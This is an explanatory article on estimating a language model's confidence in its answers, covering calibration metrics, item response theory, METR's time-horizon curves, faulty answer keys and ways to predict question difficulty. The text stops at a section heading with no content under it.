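# Estimating how likely a language model's answer is to be correct, from question difficulty and agreement across samples

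## What a confidence for one answer means and how it is checked

A language model's wrong answers often read just like its right ones. A confidence is a number between 0 and 1 given as the probability that a particular answer is correct. One way to estimate it is to measure how hard the question is and read the model's usual success rate at that difficulty from a fitted curve, called the success curve. Another is to ask the model the same question several times and count how many answers match, which gives their agreement. With either method, we need to define exactly what the number is a probability of and check how good the estimate is.

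Suppose a local historian asks a model when a town's railway station opened, and the model answers 1867. The historian can print the date in a leaflet or spend an afternoon checking it in the archive. A confidence of 0.95 might justify printing the date without checking it, but 0.6 probably doesn't. The historian then asks the model again, and it answers 1876.

### Why the same question can get different answers

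Models write in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through the procedure step by step. The model computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which the model's operator can change. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model scores the vocabulary again. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, four candidate tokens have raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 the leading token has probability 0.637, so more than a third of draws pick another token. Lowering T to 0.5 raises that probability to 0.869, and raising T to 2 cuts it to 0.453. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different draw can change the rest of the answer.

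Identical calls (separate requests to the model) often return different texts even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 distinct texts. The texts differed because the server processes requests in batches, and the batch size varies with how many requests other users are sending. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. With software that keeps the order constant, all 1,000 texts were identical.

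The texts in that experiment first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", both of which are correct. But rounding can matter more when a model reasons at length before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small differences in early tokens led to different chains of reasoning and changed the models' accuracy.

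### The next call, the modal answer and this answer

Now imagine that the historian could call the model a very large number of times, and that it would return 1867 in 60% of calls and 1876 in the other 40%. The success rate on a question is the share of independent calls that would be correct. The modal answer is the one that occurs most often in a set of samples. People run together three different events when they ask how likely the model is to be right, and their probabilities come apart quickly:

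| Event | If the station opened in 1867 | If it opened in 1876 |
|---|---|---|
| The next call is correct | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The modal answer of nine calls is correct | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| The answer already returned, 1867, is correct | 1 | 0 |

The probability for the next call is just the success rate, q. For the modal answer of nine calls, one adds up the chances that five or more of the nine are correct:

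P = Σ_{j=5..9} (9 choose j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(9−j)

In *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, Liu (2026) explains that with two possible answers, taking more votes favours whichever answer is already more likely, so voting helps when q is above one half and hurts when it is below. (With many possible answers, the correct one only has to beat the most common wrong one, so the dividing line is no longer one half.) *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a measured case in which GPT-OSS-120B judged coding work item by item, answering yes or no. On 19.8% of the items, its estimated chance of judging correctly in a single call was below one half. On those items, correctness fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine. The zero follows from the method, since the same nine runs were used both to sort the items and to supply the votes. The more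 useful figure is the 19.8%, the share of items on which extra votes made the result worse.

The bottom row of the table contains only 1 and 0. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. To minimize squared error, confidence in an answer that already exists should be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, while confidence in the next call should equal the success rate on the question. They also checked how far these two targets differ in practice, estimating success rates from 100 sampled answers per question. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, the questions on which one sampled answer was wrong had success rates anywhere from 0 to 1. One graded answer is therefore weak evidence about how often the model would get that question right.

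*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) already distinguished two of these quantities. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to one specific answer being correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability it assigns to answering the question correctly when sampled. The distinction disappears when the calls on a question are all correct or all wrong, as they must be if every call returns the same answer, because the next call, the modal answer and the answer in hand are then all correct or all wrong.

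### What the probability refers to

An ideal confidence of 1 or 0 doesn't help the historian, who doesn't know which column of the table applies. The station either opened in 1867 or it didn't, so a confidence of 0.8 has to describe a class of similar answers rather than that one alone. It means that eight in ten answers that resemble this one in the measured respects are correct. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) gives a general definition, in which the probability is taken over all inputs that share the same value of some chosen property. Statisticians call this group the reference class. Choosing the class is difficult for anyone acting on a single answer, but the usual default is all answers that received the same confidence.

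That default leads directly to the definition of calibration. Let C be the confidence attached to an answer, and let Z be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence is calibrated when

E[Z | C] = C

The equation means that among answers given confidence c, a share c are correct. If 200 answers received 0.8, about 160 of them should be right. The equation constrains only the average within each such group. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) make the same point in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, where they call calibration a property of a population, separate from accuracy. They found no calibration results in any of the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Users who want to know how well a model is calibrated usually have to check for themselves on a labelled set, meaning questions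 with known correct answers.

Besides using difficulty and agreement, one can estimate confidence by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, often with an adjustment for the answer's length. One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, though *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models are generally overconfident in their own answers, right or wrong.

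### Four ways to check a confidence

All the standard checks require the confidence C and the outcome Z for each answer in the labelled set, but they measure quite different things.

**Expected calibration error** (ECE) tests the definition of calibration directly. Confidences rarely repeat exactly, so one first sorts the N answers into bins of similar confidence. For each bin b, with n_b answers in it, one compares the share correct, acc(b), with the average confidence, conf(b), and then averages the gaps:

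ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

A bin of 100 answers with average confidence 0.85, of which 78 are correct, has a gap of 0.07. The result depends on how the answers are binned. Some researchers use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with an equal number of answers in each. Small bins also inflate ECE. If a model's confidence is a perfectly calibrated 0.7, the fraction correct in a bin of 100 answers will still differ from 0.7 by about 0.037 on average, by chance, and these differences don't cancel because ECE takes absolute values. An ECE of 0.03 on a few hundred questions is therefore hard to tell from zero.

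**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ_i (C_i − Z_i)²

Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The useful property of this score appears when one writes out its expected value for an answer that comes from a class with a share q correct:

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term on the right depends on the confidence c, and it is zero when c = q. Reporting a confidence above or below q therefore cannot improve the expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

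**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, which is how well the confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one correct and one wrong answer drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, counting a tie as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Only the order of the confidences matters, so halving all of them leaves AUROC unchanged but ruins their calibration.

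**The risk-coverage curve** fits the historian's problem most closely because it concerns a decision. The historian picks a threshold, accepts the answers whose confidence reaches it, and checks the rest in the archive. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and selective risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Moving the threshold from 0 to 1, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) does for scientific questions, traces out the whole curve, which shows, for example, the error rate at 80% coverage. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reduces the curve to a single number. It ranks the answers from most to least confident, computes the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on down to all N, and averages these rates. This average is the area under the curve, and lower is better.

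### One model, 1,000 questions

If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, the simplest way to assign confidence is to give every answer 0.7. All the answers then fall into one bin, and 70% of them are correct, so the calibration error is zero. But the same confidence for every answer doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Every comparison between a correct and a wrong answer is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

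Suppose the model is right with probability 0.9 on 500 of the questions and 0.5 on the other 500. That gives 450 + 250 = 700 correct answers, as before. Someone who can tell the two kinds of question apart can give the first group a confidence of 0.9 and the second 0.5. These confidences are equally well calibrated, and the Brier score drops to 0.17, the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5. The table below also includes an inflated version of these confidences, with 0.09 added to each.

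| Confidence attached | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Error rate on the half accepted first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 30% |
| 0.9 or 0.5, by kind of question | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 10% |
| 0.99 or 0.59, by kind of question | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.178 | 10% |

With a constant 0.7, neither half of the answers is more confident than the other, so the 30% is what a random half would give. The inflated confidences are badly calibrated, but they rank the answers just as well as the uninflated ones. A historian with time to check only half the dates would do better with them than with the perfectly calibrated constant. This is why *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after a model reasons, reports AUROC alongside the calibration measures.

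The gap between 0.21 and 0.17 is called grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) splits the expected Brier score into three parts. Calibration loss comes from confidences that differ from the share correct among answers given that confidence. Grouping loss comes from giving the same confidence to cases whose true probabilities differ. Irreducible loss remains even when every confidence equals the true probability. For the constant 0.7, calibration loss is 0, grouping loss is 0.04 (the squared distance from 0.7 to either 0.9 or 0.5), and irreducible loss is 0.17. For the inflated confidences, the three losses are 0.0081, 0 and 0.17.

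A calibrated probability can hide large differences within a group, which is the problem of grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues imagine a calibrated cancer test that gives a group of people a risk of 0.6, although everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of the others do. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) gives a similar example with coins, where a calibrated 50% for heads may mean that the coin is fair or that the predictor cannot tell apart two coins with opposite biases.

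How much of the loss counts as irreducible depends on whether one is predicting the model's success rate on a question or the correctness of a particular answer. If 0.9 and 0.5 are success rates on the questions, the remaining 0.17 comes from the randomness of individual calls, and Yang and colleagues subtract it when they score a confidence against success rates. But once an answer has been written, its true probability of being correct is 1 or 0. The 0.17 is then grouping loss too, because someone with better information could in principle remove it.

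Detecting that loss requires splitting the original groups further, because checking their calibration is not enough. If answers with confidence 0.7 are split into two equal parts, say by subject, and the shares correct are 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss in that group is at least 0.01. Perez-Lebel and colleagues base their estimator on this idea, with a correction for small samples. The estimator gives only a lower bound, because each part may still mix easy and hard cases.

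## Placing questions on a difficulty scale and fitting the success curve

Giving easy questions a higher confidence than hard ones requires a difficulty score for each question and a success curve fitted to those scores. The curve's value at a question's difficulty is the baseline probability, which is determined before anyone sees an answer. Questions that people or models have already tried can be placed on any of several difficulty scales, which require vastly different amounts of resources.

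### Human time and human ratings

One natural scale is the time a skilled person needs. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, uses it for tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a first set of 170 tasks. For example, looking up a simple fact in Wikipedia takes a minute, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. Timing the tasks took more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of skilled work, and the researchers still had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

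The length of a task also depends on who does it. On repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The models' results fitted the contractors' times, and using the maintainers' times made the tasks look too easy for the models. For example, adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the models failed at it in about 30 attempts.

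A task's length doesn't capture everything that makes it hard, and the part of the difficulty that a scale misses is the residual difficulty. Kwa and colleagues counted how many of 16 "messy" features each task had, such as a changing environment or unclear scoring. Each extra feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than length predicted. After allowing for length, different models still tended to do well or badly on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.38.

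How well human time predicts difficulty also varies by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports a strong link between task length and failure in competitive programming. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the link weakened for the best models. Rough substitutes for human time, such as video length, can be even worse predictors. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large difference in length.

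Asking people to rate difficulty is much cheaper than timing them. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, includes annotators' ratings of how long an engineer who knows the code would need to fix each one. Kwa and colleagues had contractors attempt four bugs rated at under 15 minutes, and three took longer than that (the times were 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes). Two bugs rated at one to four hours took between two and three hours each, within the rated range. Six tasks are a small sample, but if the ratings are wrong only for easy tasks, they distort the curve more for weak models than for strong ones. The task length at which Claude 3 Opus had a 50% chance of success was 0.83 minutes on the rated tasks and 6.42 minutes on METR's own tasks. For the stronger model o1, it was 51 minutes on the rated tasks and 39 minutes on METR's.

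### From error rates to item response theory

If many models have already answered a question, the share that got it wrong can serve as a difficulty score without further testing. But the score depends on which models answered. If half of a group of strong models fail question A and half of a group of weak models fail question B, both questions have an error rate of 50%, although A is clearly harder.

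Item response theory, a method from the design of human exams, deals with this by estimating the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. In its simplest form, each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty b on the same scale:

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

P, the probability of a correct answer, is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty, 0.73 when ability is one unit higher, and 0.88 when it is two units higher. If the strong models above have an ability of 2 and the weak ones −2, then question A has a difficulty of 2 and question B a difficulty of −2. A model's success curve is P plotted against difficulty b, with the model's ability θ held fixed.

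The fit starts from a table with a row for each model, a column for each question and a score Y of 1 or 0 in each cell. It looks for the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded scores most probable, by maximizing the log-likelihood, a sum over all the filled cells:

Σ [ Y · log P + (1 − Y) · log(1 − P) ]

One can fit the abilities and difficulties by alternating between them, adjusting one set while holding the other fixed, until the values settle. For this simple curve, a model's best ability is the one at which its expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. Suppose a model gets two of three questions right, with difficulties −1, 0 and 1. At θ = 0.80, its probabilities of answering correctly are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45, which add up to 2, so the fitted ability is 0.80.

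Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the fit needs a reference point. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, pull the mean of the abilities to 0 and their standard deviation to 1. They also drop the 8% of questions on which every generative model gave the same answer. If all the models are right, any sufficiently low difficulty fits equally well, so the question can't be placed on the scale.

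In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) prefer item response theory to a plain error rate because a question's difficulty should depend on how capable the models that fail it are. With the one-parameter curve, this advantage appears only when some models haven't answered some questions. If every model has answered every question, the fit uses only the number of models that got each question right, so it ranks the questions exactly as their error rates do. It still estimates how far apart the questions are in difficulty and places them on the same scale as the models' abilities.

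Building the table takes the most work. For most of their benchmarks (published sets of test questions), Sun and colleagues used 12 models of widely different ability, with up to 32 calls per question. Placing another model afterwards takes much less work because the difficulties are already known. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) did this with 50 questions per benchmark, choosing each to be as informative as possible given the answers so far. They warn that difficulties estimated under one test set-up may not carry over to another. The difficulties also describe what is hard for the models in the table, and different questions may be hard for a model with unusual strengths.

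### A slope, a floor and a ceiling

The one-parameter curve always falls at the same rate, from 1 for very easy questions to 0 for very hard ones. Three more parameters relax this:

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

The slope a sets how quickly the success rate falls as questions get harder. The floor c is the success rate from guessing, which is 1/4 with four options and 1/2 with two. The ceiling d is the success rate on questions far below the model's ability, and it can be less than 1 because even strong models occasionally get easy questions wrong. The table shows what each change does.

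| Curve | Question two units easier than the model's ability | Equal | Two units harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Slope of 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Slope of 1, floor of 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Slope of 1, floor of 0.25, ceiling of 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.34 |

With a floor of 0.25, the probability of a correct answer is halfway between the floor and the ceiling, rather than 0.5, when a question's difficulty equals the model's ability. A tempting wrong option can push models below chance, so the floor isn't a hard minimum.

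A curve with more parameters needs more data, and the fit can get stuck on a poor solution. With four parameters per question, Land and Bikel had about 80,000 numbers to estimate from 114 models. They therefore estimated the models' abilities first, with the floor fixed at chance, the ceiling fixed at 1 and one slope for each group of questions. Then they held the abilities fixed and fitted all four parameters for each question separately.

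### What repeated calls and answer probabilities add

The share of correct answers in 32 calls measures a model's success rate on a question much more precisely than one graded answer does, and Y in the log-likelihood above can be a fraction as well as 0 or 1. For multiple-choice questions, one can also record the probability the model gives to the correct option, if the provider reports it and the model answers without reasoning first.

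In a simulation with 100 questions and the one-parameter curve, Truong and colleagues recovered the difficulties almost perfectly from two models, using each model's success rate on each question. With right/wrong scores, they needed at least 64 models. But they assumed that the success rates had an error of only about 0.01. For a question that a model gets right half the time, that precision requires 2,500 calls. With 32 calls, the error is about 0.09.

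Repeated calls also can't replace a variety of models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that asking the same model again reduces noise but adds no new test-taker. Many calls to only two models could give very precise difficulty estimates that mainly reflect which questions those two tend to get wrong.

The different kinds of score are also not interchangeable. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every question has an average probability of 0.6, but its accuracy is 100% if it always picks its most probable option. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models that appeared on two public leaderboards for the same multiple-choice test. The average probability on the correct option was systematically lower than the accuracy, so the fitted abilities changed with the kind of score. The scores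 used to fit a curve should therefore come from the same way of answering as the calls whose confidence is being estimated.

### METR's time-based curve

METR replaces the estimated difficulty with the logarithm of human time. Kwa and colleagues model the probability that a model completes a task of length t as

P = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR calls the 50% time horizon, and β is the slope. Because each task's difficulty is set in advance by how long it takes humans, each model's curve has only two unknowns and can be fitted independently of the other models. The slope varies by model, whereas in standard item response theory it varies by question.

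METR gives an average slope of about 0.6 per doubling of task length. For a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, a 15-minute task is two doublings shorter, so the probability of success is σ(2 × 0.6) = σ(1.2) = 0.77.

| Task length | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.90 |
| 15 minutes | 0.77 |
| 30 minutes | 0.65 |
| 1 hour | 0.50 |
| 2 hours | 0.35 |
| 4 hours | 0.23 |

At the 80% horizon, P is 0.8, so β(log h − log t) must equal ln 4, or 1.386. Dividing by β = 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, a factor of about 5, so the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

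The slope depends on the base of the logarithm. If the formula uses natural logarithms, the same curve has a slope of 0.6 / ln 2 = 0.87. Using 0.6 in that formula by mistake gives a success probability of 0.70 for the 15-minute task and an 80% horizon of 6 minutes, half the correct length.

Often only a model's overall score on a benchmark is public. METR then assumes a slope of 0.6 and finds the horizon h at which the average predicted probability of success over all the tasks equals that score. On METR's own tasks, this estimate was usually within 25% of the horizon fitted to the full data. It can be very inaccurate when the horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length.

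A probability read from this curve is an average over tasks of similar length, and the success rate on a single task can be far from it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the average success rate over these tasks is one half, assigning each a confidence of 0.5 results in a grouping loss of at least 0.17.

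### METR's test of other curves

By early 2026 the strongest models were close to the upper end of METR's task set, where few results constrain the curve. In March 2026, after an error was found in the fitting software, METR published a note on how much the horizons depended on the choice of curve. The error had made all the slopes too shallow, and correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

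The note compares the standard curve with eleven alternatives, fitted to results on about 230 tasks:

| Alternative | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Shared slope | Gives all models the same β |
| Reliability ceiling | Multiplies every predicted probability by 0.995 |
| Beta-binomial with the same ceiling | Lets a task's success rate vary around the curve |
| Cauchy curve | Approaches 0 and 1 much more slowly |
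| Weibull curve | Treats failure like death in a survival study |
| Standard curve, least squares | Minimizes squared error, so extreme probabilities matter less |
| Cauchy curve, least squares | Combines the two changes |
| Local regression (LOESS) | Fits straight lines to nearby tasks |
| Monotone spline | Allows any smooth curve that never rises with task length |
| Isotonic regression | Requires only that success never rises with task length |
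| Rolling average | Averages over tasks within a factor of two in length |

Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon (just under 12 hours by the standard method), was the most sensitive to the choice of method. Its 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 across methods, and its 80% horizons by a factor of 2. For recent models, the alternative methods lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

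Much of the difference comes from failures on very short tasks. The standard curve can predict 99.9% success on an easy task, and a failure there counts ten times as heavily in the log-likelihood as a failure on a task with 50% predicted success. A shallower curve reduces this penalty, but it also moves the 80% point to shorter tasks and the 50% point to longer ones. To show this, METR changed every result for Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although the model's results were now better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

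The note also tests how well the curves predict held-out results. METR grouped similar tasks into families, left out one model's results on one family, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. It repeated this for every combination of model and family. The curve with a shared slope had the lowest error on both measures, so estimating a separate slope for each model apparently added more noise than information. The standard curve, the Weibull curve and local regression did almost as well. With a small labelled set, a sensible default is therefore to take the slope from other models and fit only the horizon.

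Errors in the task lengths are harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than recorded, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. These overestimates inflate the strongest models' 50% horizons, while noise in the task lengths generally lowers 80% horizons. Capping all task lengths at eight hours cut recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

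METR also added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 7 hours 40 minutes with the standard curve and 7 hours 50 minutes with the shared slope. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60% for the leading models, but the correction barely changed the shared-slope estimate.

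The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. Resampling the tasks gives confidence intervals that often extend a factor of two in each direction, and most alternative curves give horizons within them. Removing the tasks whose text is public lowers Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. All these horizons date from March 2026. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its task set can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

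### Gaps in the scale and wrong answer keys

A fitted curve gives a probability at every difficulty, including difficulties where nobody has tested the model. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about METR's first task set, counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks, yet the fitted curve put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed all of the apparently six tasks that took two to four hours, which pulled the curve down. A METR employee replied that other curves show the same growth in horizons from model to model. That supports the trend, but the baseline probability for a 90-minute task was still too low.

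Sun and colleagues measured such gaps in 25 benchmarks, after rescaling each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1. In eight benchmarks, the widest gap covered at least a tenth of the scale. In AIME24 and AIME25, two sets of 30 competition mathematics problems, the five widest gaps together covered about half of it. Small benchmarks will always have gaps. If 30 difficulties were placed at random, the widest gap would typically be about 0.13, not far below AIME24's 0.18. But HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions, has a gap of 0.165, while random placement would leave a widest gap of about 0.035.

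Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty no wider than the largest gap between questions, the benchmark may fail to detect the improvement however often one repeats the questions. The same applies to a sudden drop in the success curve. Adding questions of the missing difficulty helps. They had a language model create such questions by rewriting existing ones, and adding three per benchmark shrank the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21 to 39%.

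A benchmark's questions can also vary too little in difficulty to support a curve. Truong and colleagues found that nearly all the questions in BoolQ, a yes-or-no benchmark, were about equally difficult. The baseline probability is then much the same for every question, so the curve gives little information beyond the model's overall accuracy.

When the answer key is wrong, a strong model loses credit for a correct answer, often on an easy question. These false failures affect the fit in the same way as the failures on short tasks that distorted METR's curve, making the slope too shallow or the ceiling too low.

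Land and Bikel use item response theory to find questions whose answer key is wrong. Stronger models are normally more likely to match the key, but they are less likely to match it when it is wrong. For each question, Land and Bikel fit one success curve with its ceiling fixed at 1 and another with its ceiling fixed at 0, and flag the question if the second fits better. They applied this to about 19,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 questions with the strongest signal, 95% had a wrong key. A simpler check, which ranks questions by how many of the ten best models disagree with the key, reached 91.5%.

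These percentages rely on GPT-5.4's judgement of several strong models' opinions of each key, so if all the strong models make the same error, a correct key could be counted as wrong. Land and Bikel also read flagged questions themselves. Some keys came from automatic rules that rewarded an answer's format over its content, and others were mistakes copied from older datasets. One answer marked as better said that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings. Other questions had no single best answer, so correcting the key would not help. Before fitting a curve, it makes sense to read the flagged questions and then correct or remove them. Deleting every question that strong models get wrong would also remove hard questions with correct keys and make the model look better than it is.

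## Getting a baseline probability for a new question

The historian's question about the railway station isn't in any benchmark, so nobody has measured how difficult it is. To get a baseline probability, one has to estimate the difficulty from the question itself and read the probability off the success curve at that difficulty. The estimate will miss part of what makes the question hard or easy, so the probability may need to be moved towards one half, depending on how one fitted the curve.

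### Predicting difficulty from the text

Item response theory normally estimates a question's difficulty from many models' answers to it. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) predicted difficulty from the question's text instead. They used 217,268 questions from 22 datasets and the recorded results of 172 models. Llama-3-8B turned each question, along with a short description of its dataset, into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the content of a text. The predicted difficulty is a weighted sum of these numbers. Truong and colleagues chose the weights that made the recorded results most probable under the one-parameter curve, so they did not have to fit a separate difficulty for each question.

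For comparison, they also hid a fifth of the results and fitted the curve to the rest in the usual way, with a separate difficulty for every question. Its AUROC on the hidden results averaged 0.83, and the difficulties predicted from text did about as well. But these figures pool the results of many models, so a method scores higher just by predicting that strong models beat weak ones.

Another of their tests is closer to the historian's situation. They estimated one model's ability from 50 questions and predicted its results on 50 others, using difficulties already fitted from other models' answers. The AUROC averaged 0.78, compared with 0.5 when the model's average score was used as the prediction for every question. Predictions that use difficulties estimated from text will probably do no better than 0.78. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, and the test questions came from the same datasets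 as the training questions, so performance on a question from elsewhere could be much worse.

### Scoring what a question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tested their predictions on unfamiliar material in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). The paper describes 18 rubrics, each defining levels from 0 to 5+ for one demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science or how unusual the question is. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth score measures how hard the answer is to guess.

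GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, to predict from the 19 scores whether the model would answer correctly. They compared these classifiers with random forests that used word embeddings and with a Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the questions. The table shows averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

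| Test questions | Measure | Demand scores | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| | Calibration error | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| From new tasks | AUROC | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| | Calibration error | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| From new benchmarks | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| | Calibration error | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model ranks questions as well as the demand scores do. The demand scores are most useful when the questions come from a benchmark new to the predictor, and the historian's question is closer to that case. The calibration error of 0.01 on familiar tasks is weak evidence of a good predictor, because giving every question the model's overall accuracy would also be well calibrated there. The error of 0.04 on new benchmarks is stronger evidence, because a model's accuracy can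 vary a lot between benchmarks.

The averages don't show how much the models differed. For GPT-4o, AUROC fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but calibration error rose from 0.01 to 0.06. For o1, the most accurate model in the study, calibration error stayed below 0.02 on new benchmarks while AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these losses occurred because the 63 tasks cover only some combinations of demands and because too few of the questions are hard enough to make the strongest models fail. The shortage of hard questions must be worse for current models, which are much stronger than o1, so anyone using the method now would need harder ones.

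### Asking a language model how hard the question is

Another option is to ask a language model how difficult the question is. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) tested this on 1,031 multiple-choice questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam. The exam's official difficulties are calculated from real students' results using item response theory. Ten models rated the questions from 1 to 10, most of them with eight different prompts, and the researchers converted the official difficulties to the same scale.

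The ratings contain some information about which questions are harder. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings had the highest rank correlation with the official difficulties, at 0.37, where 1 would mean identical order. But they were less accurate than giving every question the average difficulty, with a root-mean-square error of 1.97 points compared with 1.19. All ten models underestimated the difficulty on average, o3 by about 3 points, GPT-4o by 1.8 and most of the others by about 1.

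An error of this size matters a lot when reading a probability from a curve fitted to the official difficulties. Three points on the rating scale equal two units on the exam's original scale, so with the one-parameter curve, a question that a test-taker has an even chance of answering correctly would seem to have a success probability of σ(2) = 0.88.

Brant and colleagues added a constant to each model's ratings. This roughly halved o3's error, averaged over the prompts, from 3.53 to 1.80 points, without changing the order of the questions. The error is still above 1.19 because the ratings vary too much for how little information they carry. Shrinking them towards the average would help only slightly. If the Pearson correlation is also 0.37, the best linear rescaling leaves an error of 1.19 × √(1 − 0.37²) = 1.11.

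A simpler remedy is to fit the success curve to the ratings themselves, using a labelled set. The curve then records how often the model succeeds on questions rated 4, so it works even if those questions should have been rated 7. It applies only to the rating model and prompt used to fit it. GPT-4o's ratings of the same question typically had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across the eight prompts. Refitting can't fix ratings that rank questions poorly by difficulty, and a curve based on such ratings will be nearly flat.

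The study may also understate what newer models can do. The researchers translated the questions into English and replaced the figures in 38% of them with text descriptions. But even perfect ratings would have measured difficulty for Brazilian students, and different questions may be hard for a language model.

### Reading the model's activations before it answers

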